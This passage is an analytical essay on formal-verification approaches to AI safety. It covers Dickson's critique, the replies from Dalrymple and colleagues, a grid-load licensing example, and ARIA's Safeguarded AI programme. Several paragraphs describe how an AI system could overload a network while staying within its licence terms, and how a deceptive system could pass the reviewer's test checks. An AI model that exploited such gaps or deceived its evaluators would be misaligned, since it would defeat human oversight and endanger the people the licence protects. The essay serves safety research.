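The grid case is easy in one respect, because the load on a single network determines whether an action is safe. Many actions by a powerful AI system would have no single quantity that determines whether they are safe. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the guarantees of formal verification depend on fully specified rules, which rarely exist in the real world.

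One of Dickson's examples is a chatbot that might spread misinformation. Someone who reads an answer could post it online, use it in a political speech or email it to anyone, so the builders of a world model wouldn't know whose minds to model. He also describes the software that landed a rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that the program was free of certain internal faults, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed. By his figures, about half of Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only to about 40%.

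Hatfield-Dodds is similarly sceptical in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks proofs about the biological effects of DNA are far beyond the state of the art. He likes the idea of using AI to write formally verified software, but thinks developers who did only that, instead of building generally capable AI, would lose out to competitors.

A commenter objected that Dickson's post conflates the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues with more extreme ones.

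The objection is partly right. Dalrymple and colleagues require neither a proof that harm is impossible nor a simulation of anyone's mind. They also allow one system to combine rigorous models of the engineering with less rigorous models of the social domain. The grid licence needs both kinds of model because it relies on the network's capacity, which is an engineering question, and on the 0.5 kW figure, which depends on people's habits.

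A later paper, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025), also doesn't rule out such a licence. It proves that safety, trust and human-level capability are incompatible, but it defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim. A licence that tolerates a stated probability of harm doesn't require safety in that sense.

Steve Omohundro, who with Max Tegmark wrote one of the papers Dickson criticises, argued in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified, instead of trying to verify whatever already exists. Engineers can often redesign the point where an AI system acts on a society, though they can't redesign the society itself this way. In the grid licence, for example, a device that stops a notified home from adding more than 0.5 kW would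 make the most doubtful number an engineered limit.

Another commenter pointed out how much such a proof leaves out. A programmer can prove that a program does what it should, but proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet would mean covering every way the rest of the world could go wrong. The grid licence has the same gap. It limits the load on one network, but it doesn't cover effects on the neighbouring network or on a tenant kept awake because a neighbour now runs a washing machine at midnight.

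#### Testing the replies from Dalrymple and colleagues

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the complexity objection partly by saying that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, so that the guarantee is weaker where the model is less reliable. This works well if the model includes the right uncertainty. A reviewer who thinks the response could be anything up to 1 kW per home can license 2,000 homes instead of 4,000. But for 100,000 homes, the same uncertainty leads to a refusal.

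They also argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the real world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage, because a reviewer can dispute the 0.5 kW only if someone has written it down. But needing some assumptions doesn't justify accepting a particular one, and methods differ in how much they assume about people. A licence for 285 homes can rely on the rating of a car charger, whereas one for 4,000 relies on people's habits.

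Their remaining argument is that an AI system can carry out dangerous plans reliably only in a world predictable enough to model. One weakness is that causing harm can take much less knowledge than ruling it out. An AI system that wanted to overload the network by notifying all 100,000 homes would need to know only that each would add more than 0.1 kW, which makes an overload about 98% likely. It wouldn't matter whether the true response was 0.2 kW or 2 kW. A reviewer, however, has to bound the response for every action the licence permits. An AI system can also correct its plan as it goes, so it may succeed without predicting much in advance.

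The other weakness is that the AI system may have an accurate model that the reviewer lacks. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate, and remark that such a model would be an artificial general intelligence. Suppose the system has learned that a certain wording makes people switch on everything they own, adding 2 kW per home, while the reviewer's evidence only covers responses up to 0.5 kW. If the licence doesn't fix the wording, the system can notify 4,000 homes, stay within the licence's terms and overload the network 84% of the time. So the better the system predicts people, the more the reviewer has to restrict what it may do, unless there is some way to use the system's knowledge.

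The reviewer could ask the system for its predictions and check them. If 300 in a row prove correct, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, provided the next prediction is like the others. But most of the predictions that can be checked are about small actions, and the reviewer most needs the ones about large actions. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that a deceptive system may recognise when it is being tested. Such a system could pass all 300 checks and still be wrong when the reviewer relied on it.

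A separate AI system of similar ability could act as the predictor instead. Wang and colleagues note that the value of such an evaluator depends on whether it is sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates and whether its simulated conditions cover the actual ones. A developer can work towards independence, but covering the conditions of a society-wide action is harder because no records exist of people responding to that action at that scale.

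For now, the case for licensing society-wide action is strongest where physical or institutional limits restrict how people can respond, whatever they think of the policy. If only a forecast of behaviour suggests that the response will be limited, a reviewer has good reason to license a smaller action.

### Where the Safeguarded AI programme stands

The largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), designed by David Dalrymple. The programme originally planned to build a "gatekeeper" that would let AI systems act in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials only with quantitative guarantees. It also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through such gatekeepers.

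The programme has since changed course. It cancelled an £18 million award for machine-learning research. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI companies were progressing faster than he had expected, and that he thought many of the capabilities the programme needed would soon arrive anyway. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moves that money into open-source tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

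The first applications of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* are now in cybersecurity. Its web page lists eight projects, sharing £22 million, that test whether AI can help prove properties of widely used software and hardware. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, but the first-round projects continue to their scheduled end. The funding page also invites further proposals for verified software, which a separate team will try to break.

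ARIA's stated reasons for this change are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, not the difficulty of modelling people, so the change is weak evidence for the critics. Still, software avoids much of that difficulty. Attackers respond to a firewall, but a proof that covers every possible input holds whatever they send, so nobody has to predict their behaviour.

Ammann lists energy grids, epidemiology and macroeconomics as possible later applications. For scientific models, including those of epidemics and the economy, she suggests that the target of verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". That could make such models easier to audit and combine. But if consistency means only that a model has no internal contradictions and fits the available records, it would not be enough for a licence. For the two roads with the same past, a model in which drivers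 respond to forecasts and one in which they don't would both pass this test.
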